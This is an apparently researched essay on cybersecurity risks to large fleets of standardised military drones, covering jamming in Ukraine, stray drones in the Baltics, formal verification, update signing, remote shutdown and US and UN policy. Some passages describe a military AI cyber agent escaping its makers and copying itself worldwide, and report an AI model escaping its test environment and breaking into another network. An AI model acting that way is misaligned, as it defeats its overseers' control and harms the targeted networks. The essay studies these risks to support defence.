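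A proof also depends on the code and hardware that the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes tests of another verified program, a version of the compression library zlib. The tests found a memory error in the supporting code that runs programs written in Lean, a language for writing proofs. The proof was based on the assumption that this code worked correctly. Claude's proofs are less exposed to this problem because they cover the compiled code that the processor runs, but the real processor and operating system must still behave like the model of them used in the proofs.

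A program can do something disastrous without crashing, and for weapons this is the largest gap in a proof that a program never crashes. PX4 obeys unsigned commands by default, and such a proof would not change that. Viasat's modems also worked as designed when they executed the attacker's commands. To rule out such attacks, somebody would have to state and prove a stronger property, such as "the quadcopter obeys only commands signed with its own key". That proof would not help if an enemy stole the key, or stop a painted pattern from fooling the recognition model.

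Memory errors are among the most useful flaws for an attacker who wants to run code on a drone. If drone makers could prove that the code that reads radio messages and video had none, they would rule out a whole class of exploits on every drone running that code. Nobody has published such a proof for the complete software of a fielded weapon.

Lohn examined nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and concluded that the field is too varied for AI to favour one side throughout. The same seems true of fleets, where AI probably helps the defender more if a drone is new and updated weekly, and the attacker more if it is old and nobody maintains it.

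### Could the attacking AI be the bigger danger?

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) worry more about AI that plans and carries out cyberattacks without human help than about hacked weapons. They argue that such an agent could cause a catastrophe if its makers lost control of it.

Their argument starts from the stages of a cyberattack, from studying the target to doing the damage. In 2025, separate AI tools could already do every stage except the last with almost no human help, so the remaining work was mostly to combine them into one agent. Governments have reasons to build such an agent, because they could pressure an enemy by threatening its electricity, fuel and water. A small country without nuclear weapons might want one that would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its leadership. Rivals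 might also rush their agents into service before testing them properly. An agent that escaped could copy itself around the world and store pieces of itself on many computers, and defenders could never be sure they had found all of it.

Dubber and Lazar think a cyber agent escapes the limits on physical weapons, because software needs no ammunition and can copy itself. A drone that has escaped human control still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, which limits the damage it can do. They compare a single rogue weapon of this kind to an industrial accident, and add that people can fit physical controls and overrides even to the most powerful weapons.

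They argue that such an agent would not be too fragile, because network messages follow clear, published rules, unlike what a drone's camera sees. Two simple worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. One objection is that a large AI model would be easy to spot as it copied itself, but thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of big companies without anyone noticing in time. These arguments show that serious harm is possible, but they are less convincing about a lasting global catastrophe, since people recovered from both worms. The agent would also need powerful computers and electricity, and might shut itself down in places if it attacked the power supply.

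Events since then have made part of the argument more plausible. According to Booz Allen, an AI model escaped its test environment in July 2026, found new flaws by itself and broke into another organisation's network. But one break-in is a long way from an agent that spreads worldwide and survives attempts to remove it.

The claim that physical weapons are limited is true of one rogue drone but weaker for a hacked fleet. An agent that got into the update server for 10,000 quadcopters would not need its own supply chain, because the army would already have provided the batteries and explosives. Each quadcopter could still explode only once, and the army would presumably stop sending more.

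## Does the record of recent wars support the warning?

There is no widely reported case of anyone taking over a large number of military drones through their software. It may have happened in secret or attracted little notice, but the well-known wartime attacks are simpler. Enemies have intercepted drones' video, jammed their signals and fed them false positions. Iran may have used the last method to capture one valuable aircraft.

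### Intercepted video and a captured drone

In December 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had used SkyGrabber, a $26 program for capturing satellite downloads, to record live video from American Predator drones. American troops had found the recordings on the militants' laptops. The video link had no encryption, so the militants didn't have to break into anything. There was no sign that they had controlled a drone or interfered with its flight.

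The same weakness affected much of the fleet for years. The US military had known about it since the 1990s, when it flew drones over Bosnia, but assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it. In 2012 Wired reported that more than half of the Predators and their larger successors, the Reapers, still lacked full encryption. This is a clear wartime example of a shared flaw in military drones, although it only let the enemy watch the drones' video, not control them.

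Two years after the video story, Iran displayed an American RQ-170, a stealth spy drone, with little visible damage. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed its control link and then spoofed its satellite navigation, so that it landed in Iran as though it were at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction. Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the question.

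Spoofing can bring down some drones. In 2012 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys used fake GPS signals to make a small helicopter drone register that it was climbing. The drone dived to correct the error, and a safety pilot had to save it. But the drone relied on civilian signals, whereas a military aircraft can normally use encrypted ones. Even if Iran's claim to have captured an American drone by spoofing is true, the method worked on one aircraft and would have to be repeated near each of the others.

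Malicious software has also reached equipment close to weapons. In 2011 it got into computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews flew Predator and Reaper drones by satellite. The Air Force said the program was built to steal login details, had spread on portable hard drives and had not reached the flight controls.

A case from Ukraine shows how easily people can exaggerate the effects of a hack. In 2016 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that Russian hackers had hidden malicious software in a copy of an app that Ukrainian gunners used to aim howitzers. It linked the app to the loss of more than 80% of Ukraine's howitzers of that type. CrowdStrike later cut the figure to 15–20%, after the research institute that had supplied the data said the company had misread the data. Whether the app contributed to any of those losses is still disputed.

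### Jamming in Ukraine

Jamming has affected far more weapons than any known hack. In 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Russian electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing, was a major cause.

Jamming can also make a whole class of weapons much less useful. Daniel Patt, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, told Congress in 2024 that the American Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, at first hit its targets 70% of the time in Ukraine, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, because Russia had adapted its jamming. Every shell depended on the same kind of signal, so Russia could make all those fired within range of its jammers less effective without touching their software. The effect was reversible, however, and an unjammed Excalibur still worked.

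### The drones that crossed into NATO countries

The most alarming recent reports are that Russia has steered Ukrainian drones onto the territory of Ukraine's allies. On 23 March 2026 a Ukrainian drone crashed in Lithuania. Two days later one crashed in Latvia and another hit a power-station chimney at Auvere in Estonia. OSW judged in *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026) that Russian electronic warfare had probably diverted them during attacks on Russia's Baltic oil ports. Höller's *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (2026) reports that on 7 May drones hit an oil depot in Rēzekne, Latvia, about 40 kilometres from the Russian border, and damaged four empty tanks. Latvia's defence minister resigned, and its prime minister resigned soon after.

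Ukraine has confirmed launching the drones that hit the depot. There is also good evidence of heavy interference with navigation in the region. A Lithuanian official counted 36 spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast, up from three in early 2025 (Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026)). The official put their range at 450 kilometres but did not explain how Lithuania measured this. Russia has frequently denied interfering with navigation in Europe. Finland's communications agency, Traficom, recorded round-the-clock interference with aviation in the south and centre of the country (*Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026)).

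It is much less certain that Russia diverted the drones on purpose. On 31 March Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Ukraine had intelligence showing this (Kyiv Independent's *Russia redirected Ukrainian drones toward Finland, Baltic states, Ukraine says* (2026)). He repeated the accusation after the Latvian strike, and Höller called that statement the strongest public confirmation so far. But Ukraine has an interest in blaming Russia for damage that Ukrainian drones did to Ukraine's allies.

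*How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) attributes the steering claim to Lithuania as well, but the Lithuanian statements in Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026) were more cautious. The official who counted the antennas described what they could do, and an adviser to Lithuania's president said only that deliberate redirection was possible.

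Two official investigations have since pointed towards accident. Finnish police and border guards examined four Ukrainian drones that came down in March and April, all carrying explosives, and blamed strong jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland combined with the weather (Lehto, 2026, *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*). Estonian prosecutors could not establish where the Auvere drone came from because the explosion had destroyed too much of it. They closed the case in October, having found no grounds to believe anyone had deliberately attacked Estonia (Daily Baltic, 2026, *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident*).

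Jamming and wind could plausibly carry a drone that far. A drone without satellite signals has to estimate its position from its own movements, and its errors grow as it flies. If it held its heading without correcting for a crosswind of 10 metres per second, it would drift 36 kilometres in an hour. A drone already flying near a border could cross it with a smaller error. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine flies its drones close to the Baltic states on purpose, because Russia won't want to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denies this.

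Steering a drone into a particular building is harder than pushing it off course. If a spoofer sends a false signal that shows a drone's position as 10 kilometres east of its route, the drone turns west to correct the error and ends up 10 kilometres west of its route. To choose where the drone lands, the spoofer would need to know where it was heading and keep it under the false signal for long enough.

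In September the reverse apparently happened. Lithuania's president said that Ukrainian electronic warfare seemed to have pushed a Russian drone into Lithuania, where NATO jets shot it down (Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026)). This was probably an accident, since Ukraine had no evident reason to send a Russian drone into a friendly country. The incident doesn't rule out deliberate Russian diversions, but it suggests that some drones would stray without them.

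Onboard AI may have contributed to the Latvian strike. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* raises the possibility that jamming left a drone relying on a recognition model, which mistook the Latvian depot for a similar-looking Russian one. Latvian military experts also suggested that AI could explain why two drones crashed near the same depot, according to Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones*. Alternatively, both drones may have had the same destination and received the same false position, so they would have missed by the same distance in the same direction. The reports also disagree on basic facts, as Kyiv Post dates the crashes to 7 and 8 May, while Just Security describes three drones on 7 May, only one of which exploded at the depot.

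Relatively few of the hundreds of drones Ukraine has sent towards north-western Russia have strayed, according to *Baltic drone incidents and Russian narratives*, from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2026) covers Russian as well as Ukrainian drones from the start of 2025 to May 2026. Its count is probably too low, because the authorities did not always say how many drones had crossed the border. The incidents have continued, with at least four drones entering Baltic airspace in one night in November, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026).

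These cases support the modest claim that more drones lead to more diversions. None of the reports describes Russia breaking into the drones' software, and nothing suggests that it could divert the whole Ukrainian fleet at once. But even a few stray drones brought down a government and led NATO's Baltic air patrol to fire its first missile in the alliance's defence.

### Why jamming is more common than hacking

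Jamming usually takes fewer resources than hacking. An army can jam a drone it has never examined, and doing so does not reveal a secret flaw. Hacking also achieves less when most drones would fail anyway. In 2025 Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones did not reach their targets. If 70% fail, an enemy who hacks and disables 1,000 of them prevents only about 300 hits.

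Shooting drones down loses some of its cost advantage as fleets grow. If stopping each drone takes one $3,000 interceptor, stopping 60,000 costs $180 million. The exploit in the earlier example cost $5 million regardless of how many drones it worked on. The cost of jamming depends more on the area covered than on the number of drones, so jamming should stay cheap against large fleets that need a signal.

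Hacking an unusual system also takes long preparation. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that the sabotage of Iran's enrichment plant required detailed intelligence, specialised engineering and careful testing. Such operations therefore favour strong countries over weak ones. Max Smeets added in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that, besides exploits, a military hacking force needs skilled people, tools, computer infrastructure and an organisation that can coordinate them, and few countries have built all of these.

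The most valuable drones are probably the hardest to prepare a cyberattack against. Zeniewski's *UAVs at crossroads of modern warfare and cyber security* contrasts the rudimentary security of most consumer drones with the stronger encryption and data links of the Reaper and Turkey's TB2. Even those can be vulnerable if an attacker compromises their updates, ground stations or suppliers.

Standardisation weakens Lindsay's argument. The Stuxnet attackers prepared for one plant, whereas an attacker who studies a standard quadcopter can use what they learn against every copy and practise on crashed ones. AI has also made exploits much cheaper since Lindsay and Smeets wrote. It has helped less with the other things on Smeets's list, so a small armed group would probably still struggle to run a long campaign against a military network.

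Another explanation is that cheap drones don't last long enough to be worth hacking. In a 2022 RUSI study, Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Watling and others estimated that Ukrainian quadcopters survived about three flights on average and fixed-wing drones about six. Malicious code in such a drone would soon be lost with it, but could last longer in ground stations, large aircraft and drones in long-term storage.

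Weapons and countermeasures in Ukraine also change quickly, sometimes within weeks. An attacker who spends six months on an exploit may find that the enemy has replaced the radio it targets, though the flight program may stay the same. Standardised fleets usually change more slowly. The Americans, for example, took years to encrypt the Predators' video. This explanation would therefore be much weaker for a fleet bought in bulk and kept for a decade.

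Some successful attacks have stayed secret for more than a decade. In 2010 the leader of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, said that his group had intercepted Israeli drone video before a 1997 ambush that killed 12 Israeli commandos. In 2016 The Intercept published leaked documents showing that British and American intelligence had been watching Israeli drone video since 1998.

Both were cases of spying, which is easier to hide than sabotage. An army might overlook a hack that disabled a few dozen drones, but it could hardly miss 10,000 attacking their own side, and soldiers on both sides would probably film it. Secrecy is therefore a good explanation for the lack of known spying cases, but not for the lack of mass attacks. Larger fleets would make mass attacks even harder to hide.

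Cheap jamming probably explains most of the pattern in Ukraine, since both armies use it every day and it stops many drones. The other explanations are harder to separate because the same drones are cheap, short-lived and frequently modified.

### How jamming leads to more autonomy

Armies respond to jamming by making drones that rely less on radio signals, using fibre-optic cable or onboard AI. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need one or two drones for each hit instead of almost seven. Few armies would give up that gain to avoid a kind of hacking that nobody has yet seen happen.

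As these drones spread, jammers become less useful, and the enemy has more reason to spend money on other attacks. Tampering with the recognition model, or with the software before launch, becomes more valuable because it still works when the radio is off. Altering the stored images that some drones use to navigate becomes more valuable for the same reason. If one office prepares those images for every brigade, an attacker who alters them could misdirect many drones.

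Hacking would still have to compete with simpler methods, such as nets, decoys and guns. In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn argues that unreliable autonomous weapons may favour the defending side, because defenders have more control over what the weapons see. Kallenborn thinks manipulation could, in an extreme case, make the weapons fire on their own side.

The shift to autonomy could therefore mean fewer successful attacks but make the worst ones larger, because jamming affects only one area, while a poisoned model can affect the whole fleet.

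### What the lack of cases can show

Russia and Ukraine have been fighting a full-scale war for almost five years, and each has strong reasons to use any exploit that would disable the other's drones. No mass takeover is known to have happened there, which is better evidence of safety than it would be in peacetime, when an attacker might be saving an exploit for later. The evidence is still limited, because a rare event might not occur in five years.

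The table shows the chance that five years would pass without a publicly known mass takeover, for different annual chances that one happens. The last column assumes that only half of all takeovers become public.

| Annual chance of a mass takeover | No public case in five years if all become public | No public case in five years if half become public |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 98% |
| 10% | 59% | 77% |
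| 30% | 17% | 44% |
| 50% | 3% | 24% |

The record is good evidence against a 50% annual chance of a takeover, at least if most takeovers would become public. It is only weak evidence for 1% over 10%, a difference that matters a great deal for a fleet whose loss could decide a war. Someone who began by thinking 1% and 10% equally likely, and expected every takeover to become public, should now give 1% a probability of about 62%.

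Counting more wars would help only if their weapons were similar to the ones the warning is about. The Predators over Iraq had human pilots, and so do most FPV drones in Ukraine. Few drones in past wars belonged to fleets of tens of thousands that shared an AI model and update server, so the lack of attacks on such fleets is partly because they are new. Most of the war in Ukraine also took place before AI made exploits as cheap as they became in 2026.

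Safety engineers often study rare accidents through smaller events that could have led to one. The equivalents here include the unencrypted Predator video, the malicious program at Creech, the disrupted servers behind Russia's modified drones and the attack on Viasat's modems. These incidents show that attackers have managed several steps in a mass takeover separately, but not how often anyone could complete all of them against one fleet.

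Stronger evidence would be many identical drones failing at the same time in places too far apart for one jammer to reach, especially if their radios were off. Investigators would have to recover enough of the drones to tell an attack from an ordinary software fault. The Estonian prosecutors could not do this with the remains of one drone.

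## What keeps the risk down as fleets grow?

Armies can protect their fleets without knowing exactly how likely a mass takeover is. The expected loss from a shared flaw depends on the chance that a usable flaw exists, the chance that someone uses it, the number of weapons it reaches, and the damage each does before someone intervenes. Suppose the flight software on 10,000 quadcopters has a 50% chance of containing such a flaw, and an enemy has a 2% chance each year of using it if it exists. The army would lose an average of 100 quadcopters a year.

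Halving either chance, or the number of quadcopters the flaw reaches, would halve that average. But if the army only makes an attack less likely, it can still lose all 10,000 at once. An army that mainly fears a single huge loss should therefore care more about limiting how far an attack can spread and how much damage it can do.

| Measure | What it mainly reduces | Something it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
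| Formally verified software | The chance that a flaw exists | An enemy with a stolen key |
| Signed updates | The chance that someone can use the update server | Theft of the signing key |
| Isolated networks | The chance of an attack, and its reach | An infected USB stick |
| A separate key for every weapon | The number reached | A bug in the code that checks the keys |
| Staged updates | The number reached | Malicious code that waits before acting |
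| Several independent designs | The number reached | A flaw in a part they share |
| Physical arming switch | The damage | A takeover after a soldier has armed the weapon |
| Limits on time and area | The damage | An attack on something within the limits |

### The HACMS trials

In 2012, DARPA began its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which tested formally verified software on real aircraft years before AI made proofs easier to produce. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a red team easily took over an ordinary research quadcopter at the start. Engineers then rewrote the quadcopter's critical software in programming languages that rule out common memory errors, and proved that parts of it behaved correctly. After 18 months, the red team got six weeks with the new version and all its source code, and could not break in.

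The programme also used the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. Engineers installed seL4, a verified kernel, which is the core program that decides what every other program may read or change. They ran unverified software, such as the camera's, in a sealed compartment. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a flight in Arizona in February 2017 during which rogue camera software and an infected USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

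This is good evidence that sealed compartments can stop an attacker from moving, as the Jeep hackers did, from an unimportant program to the one that steers. It's weaker evidence about weapons in a war, because the red team was friendly and had limited time, and the trials did not test a recognition model that chooses targets.

The main cost of verifying software used to be labour. The seL4 kernel has roughly 10,000 lines of code, and verifying it took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a flight program of 500,000 lines would take 1,000 person-years. AI has since made such proofs much cheaper, as Claude's work on 123 software libraries showed. As with a security review, the cost per weapon falls as the fleet grows. But someone has to update the proof whenever the code changes, which is a burden for drones that get new software every few weeks.

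### Keys and updates

Giving every quadcopter its own key limits what an enemy can learn from a captured one, but the ground-control set needs the keys too. If the army fielded one set for every 20 drones, as in the Pentagon's terms, a captured set would expose 20 drones if it held only their keys. The army could simplify storage by computing each key from a master key and the quadcopter's serial number, but anyone who stole the master key could then command all 10,000 quadcopters.

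Separate keys add little expense but a lot of work. If loading a key takes two minutes, loading 60,000 drones takes 2,000 hours, and the army has to repeat the job whenever it changes the keys. A unit that runs out of drones also can't use its neighbour's until its tablets have the neighbour's keys.

An army can strengthen signed updates by requiring two signatures, one from the manufacturer and one from its own testers, so that a thief would need both secret keys. The quadcopters should also refuse old versions. Otherwise an enemy could reinstall last year's software, which has a valid signature and flaws that are now public.

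Staging an update means sending it to a few weapons first. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 quadcopters get it on the first day, another 900 after three days and the rest after a week. If a malicious update makes quadcopters crash immediately, the army loses 100 and stops the rollout. Staging doesn't help if the malicious code activates a month after it is installed, because by then all 10,000 quadcopters have it.

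A faulty update in 2024 showed what can happen when updates aren't released in stages. On 19 July the security company CrowdStrike sent the update to its customers' Windows computers all at once. About 8.5 million crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, even though CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Checking a signature would not have prevented the crash, because the update did come from CrowdStrike. The company said afterwards that it would release such updates in stages.

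Staging also delays repairs, so the 9,000 quadcopters in the last stage stay exposed for longer after a fix becomes public. The army could skip the stages for urgent fixes, but then an attacker who controlled the update system would label a malicious update urgent.

### Separate networks and separate designs

An army can keep its update server off the internet and bring new software to it by hand. It can also use a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. Quadcopters could then report their condition to headquarters, but nobody there could send commands back over that link. Giving each of ten brigades its own server would limit one break-in to about 1,000 quadcopters.

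Isolation slows work down, and soldiers under pressure tend to bypass it, for example by plugging in a personal phone. Ten servers also need ten competent teams. If the army has only enough experts for three, the other seven servers may be easier to break into than a single well-run server would be.

Using several independent designs reduces the size of each loss, as calculated earlier, but the army has to review the security of every design. At $5 million per review, reviewing one design adds $83 to the cost of each drone in a fleet of 60,000. Reviewing ten adds $833, more than a quarter of the $3,000 the Pentagon hopes to pay for a drone. Ten designs would also require ten sets of spare parts and training courses. The army might get much of the benefit more cheaply by buying two or three designs and making sure they have separate flight programs, keys and servers.

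### Switches, timers and boundaries

A physical arming switch breaks the circuit between a quadcopter's computer and its detonator until a soldier pulls out a pin, and no software can reconnect it. American safety standards for fuzes already require at least two independent safety features, which respond to different signs of a real launch, such as acceleration and spin. A quadcopter takes off gently and doesn't spin, so its designers have to find other signs.

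A pin is cheap, but somebody has to be there to pull it. In June 2025, Ukraine hid 117 drones in trucks and launched them by remote control near Russian air bases, with no soldiers present. Armies that want to launch hundreds of drones from containers will probably replace the pin with an electronic switch, which an attacker might be able to operate.

Limits on time and area reduce what a hijacked weapon can reach after launch. A quadcopter that flies at 60 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes can reach any target within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If a timer disarms the warhead after 10 minutes, the area falls to about 310 square kilometres. The timer should be a separate circuit, because an attacker who controls the flight software could change a limit stored there. An area limit that relies on satellite navigation can also fail, because false signals can make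 a quadcopter outside the boundary register a position inside it.

Tight limits also waste weapons. A drone that meets a headwind, or has to search for a truck that has moved, might disarm itself just before it arrives.

### Remote shutdown

A command that disables weapons remotely seems an obvious defence against hijacking, and similar commands have worked on stolen farm machines. In 2022, Russian troops took almost $5 million worth of equipment from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya. CNN reported that the thieves could not start the machines because someone had locked them remotely.

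But an enemy who obtained the shutdown command for a fleet of weapons could disable the fleet just before a battle. Let a be the yearly chance that an enemy hijacks the fleet, e the chance that the shutdown command then works, and H the harm it would prevent. Let b be the yearly chance that an enemy steals the command and uses it, and L the harm from losing the fleet that way. Adding the command reduces the expected harm only if

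aeH > bL

Suppose a hijacked fleet would do five times as much harm as a disabled one, and a shutdown command has a 50% chance of working. The command is worth having only if a hijacking is more than 0.4 times as likely as theft of the command. Hijackings could easily be rarer than that, because disabling a fleet is usually much easier than commanding it. The command may also be unlikely to work, since a competent hijacker would try to remove the shutdown function first, and a quadcopter with its radio off would never receive the command.

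Designers can make the choice less stark by limiting the harm a stolen command could do. They could give each brigade its own code and require two officers to approve its use. The command could also make a quadcopter land and stay disarmed until a soldier resets it by cable, rather than erase its software. An enemy who stole such a code might then put one brigade's quadcopters out of action for a few hours. That could still decide a battle, but the army would not lose the weapons for good.

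Another option is to give each quadcopter a permit that expires 30 days after a soldier loads it by cable. A stolen quadcopter would then stop working when its permit ran out, without needing a command. Permits would not stop a mass attack that lasts an hour. They would also let an enemy ground the whole fleet within a month by destroying the system that issues them.

In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on military AI that rules out shutdown codes held by manufacturers, at least on paper. According to LexBlog's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), agencies must use contracts to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. A code held only by the military would comply unless an enemy stole it. Read literally, the rule also bars manufacturers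 from sending updates that the military has not approved, which would be a useful protection.

The same problem is harder for countries that import weapons. In March 2025 the Pentagon's F-35 office denied that the aircraft had a "kill switch", after European buyers worried that Washington could ground their jets. Those buyers still depend on the United States for software and spare parts, and losing that support could make their fleets less useful even if there is no kill switch.

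### What fast fielding leaves out

Most of these measures would add little to the price of a fleet but could delay it. At $3,000 each, 60,000 drones cost $180 million. A $10 chip to protect each drone's key would add about 0.3%, and a $5 million security review would add less than 3%. But the chip might be another part that companies cannot get from approved suppliers, and a thorough review might take months when orders come in rounds about six months apart.

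The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to start operating by 1 October 2027. It would bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". A single command could require separate keys and staged updates for every drone, which separate offices would struggle to do, but it could also run the same software on all of them.

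Common interfaces create a similar conflict, because the Army wants its weapons to exchange data freely, while isolating them requires blocking most exchanges. One compromise would let a drone send its position to other systems through an open interface but accept orders only from its own ground station. The Army would lose part of what it wants, because another unit's software could track the drone but not direct it.

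Releasing updates in stages conflicts with the wish to update everything at once. An army secretary who promises to push new software to equipment around the world is promising speed, and a commander whose soldiers are dying because of a known fault will reasonably want the fix that day. It would help to decide in peacetime which faults justify skipping the stages and who has to agree.

Testing may also shrink further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its independent test office, DOT&E, by two-thirds.

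### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American policy on autonomous weapons, replaced a 2012 version in January 2023. It requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering that match the harm an intruder could cause. Testers must repeatedly check whether a weapon can survive cyberattacks, and its makers must design its AI to resist spoofing and adversarial inputs. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator.

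The directive also covers updates. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unexpected behaviour. After the first round of operational testing, further changes need their own tests to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. These two requirements conflict when a serious flaw needs a fast repair.

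Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval, although the cybersecurity and testing rules still apply to them. Some supervised defensive weapons are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

The exemption from senior review depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, which is a weak guide to what a hacker could make it do. Thousands of Neros's Archer AI drones could enter service without that review because an operator picks their targets, even though an attacker might be able to remove that step.

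The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered it to review the text every year after that. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending and argued for clearer definitions instead of a complete rewrite.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, asking how the Pentagon would limit the danger if a revision sped up fielding or shortened testing. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his view that the 2023 rules help ensure that weapons are "suitably robust to adversarial manipulation". A faster process would not necessarily weaken that protection, and yearly reviews could help the rules keep up with new attacks. But testing less would be an easy way to save time, and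 the effects might go unnoticed until an enemy attacked.

### Risk approvals and defence acts

The Pentagon uses a separate process to decide whether a computer system is secure enough to use. In September 2025 it announced a replacement for its Risk Management Framework, which critics considered slow and too dependent on checklists. The new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct has five phases, from design to operations, and relies more on automated checks and continuous monitoring.

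Continuous monitoring should catch some problems that an approval every few years would miss, though it can't cover a quadcopter that is switched off in a crate. Two other principles of the new process matter more for large fleets. "Inheritance" lets a system rely on the protections of a shared service, and "reciprocity" lets one office accept another's security assessment. Both save a lot of repeated work, but if the shared service is weak or the first assessment was wrong, many weapons have the same problem.

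In the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a department-wide policy on AI security that addresses threats such as model tampering, prompt injection and model theft. The act also calls for security requirements for companies that sell AI to the Pentagon, covering risks such as poisoned data and weak points in the supply chain. Those requirements could protect many fleets at once, since several drone makers may build on one company's model. The fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

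The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 act, finished on 10 June 2026, would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require weapons to have a way for people to intervene or end an attack, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That could help investigators notice the same odd fault in several units, which a single unit might blame on bad luck. Both chambers of Congress would have to approve the proposals before they became law.

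The manual controls might bring back the shutdown problem if they work by radio, because a radio override needs as much protection as any other command. An override that works only beside the weapon is hard for a distant hacker to use.

### The UN talks

International rules cover hacking in much less detail. In 2019 the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under principle (f), countries developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", and the risk that terrorists will acquire the weapons. The principle is not legally binding, and a government could satisfy it by considering the risk without acting on it.

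The convention's review conference in November 2026 did not add a cybersecurity rule. It gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and left open whether the instrument would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia could block a mandate for treaty negotiations. Campaigners counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

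The mandate's wording got weaker during the last night. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about 2 a.m. the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Both phrases were gone by 3:30, reportedly because Russia objected. Løvold supports a treaty and considers the result a failure, while the Swiss ambassador who presided called it a "significant step forward". The experts could still propose rules on hacking, but the mandate, as reported, doesn't require them to.

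Even a binding treaty requiring separate keys would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but to confirm that a fleet has separate keys they would need access to its software, which no army wants to show a rival.

### One weapon at a time

Nearly all these rules apply to one type of weapon, one computer system or one supplier. Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The number of weapons is not on that list, so an army could get approval for a design, build 100 and later build 100,000 without another review. An official could argue that the larger fleet needs a review because it would attract new countermeasures, but the directive does not require anyone to make that argument.

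The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. An update server for ten kinds of drone might therefore get security approval as an ordinary computer system, even though breaking into it could do more harm than breaking into any one of the drones. The wider definition that CSIS proposes would bring shared targeting software, and perhaps the servers behind it, under the weapons rules, but it would not by itself limit how many weapons can depend on one server.

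Some existing programmes look beyond individual weapons. In 2017 Congress called for a Strategic Cybersecurity Program to protect the systems behind critical missions, including long-range strikes and nuclear forces. Examining all the systems behind a mission can reveal a network that several weapons share. But officials might not class a cheap drone as critical when the army owns a few hundred, and they might not revisit that decision when it owns 100,000.

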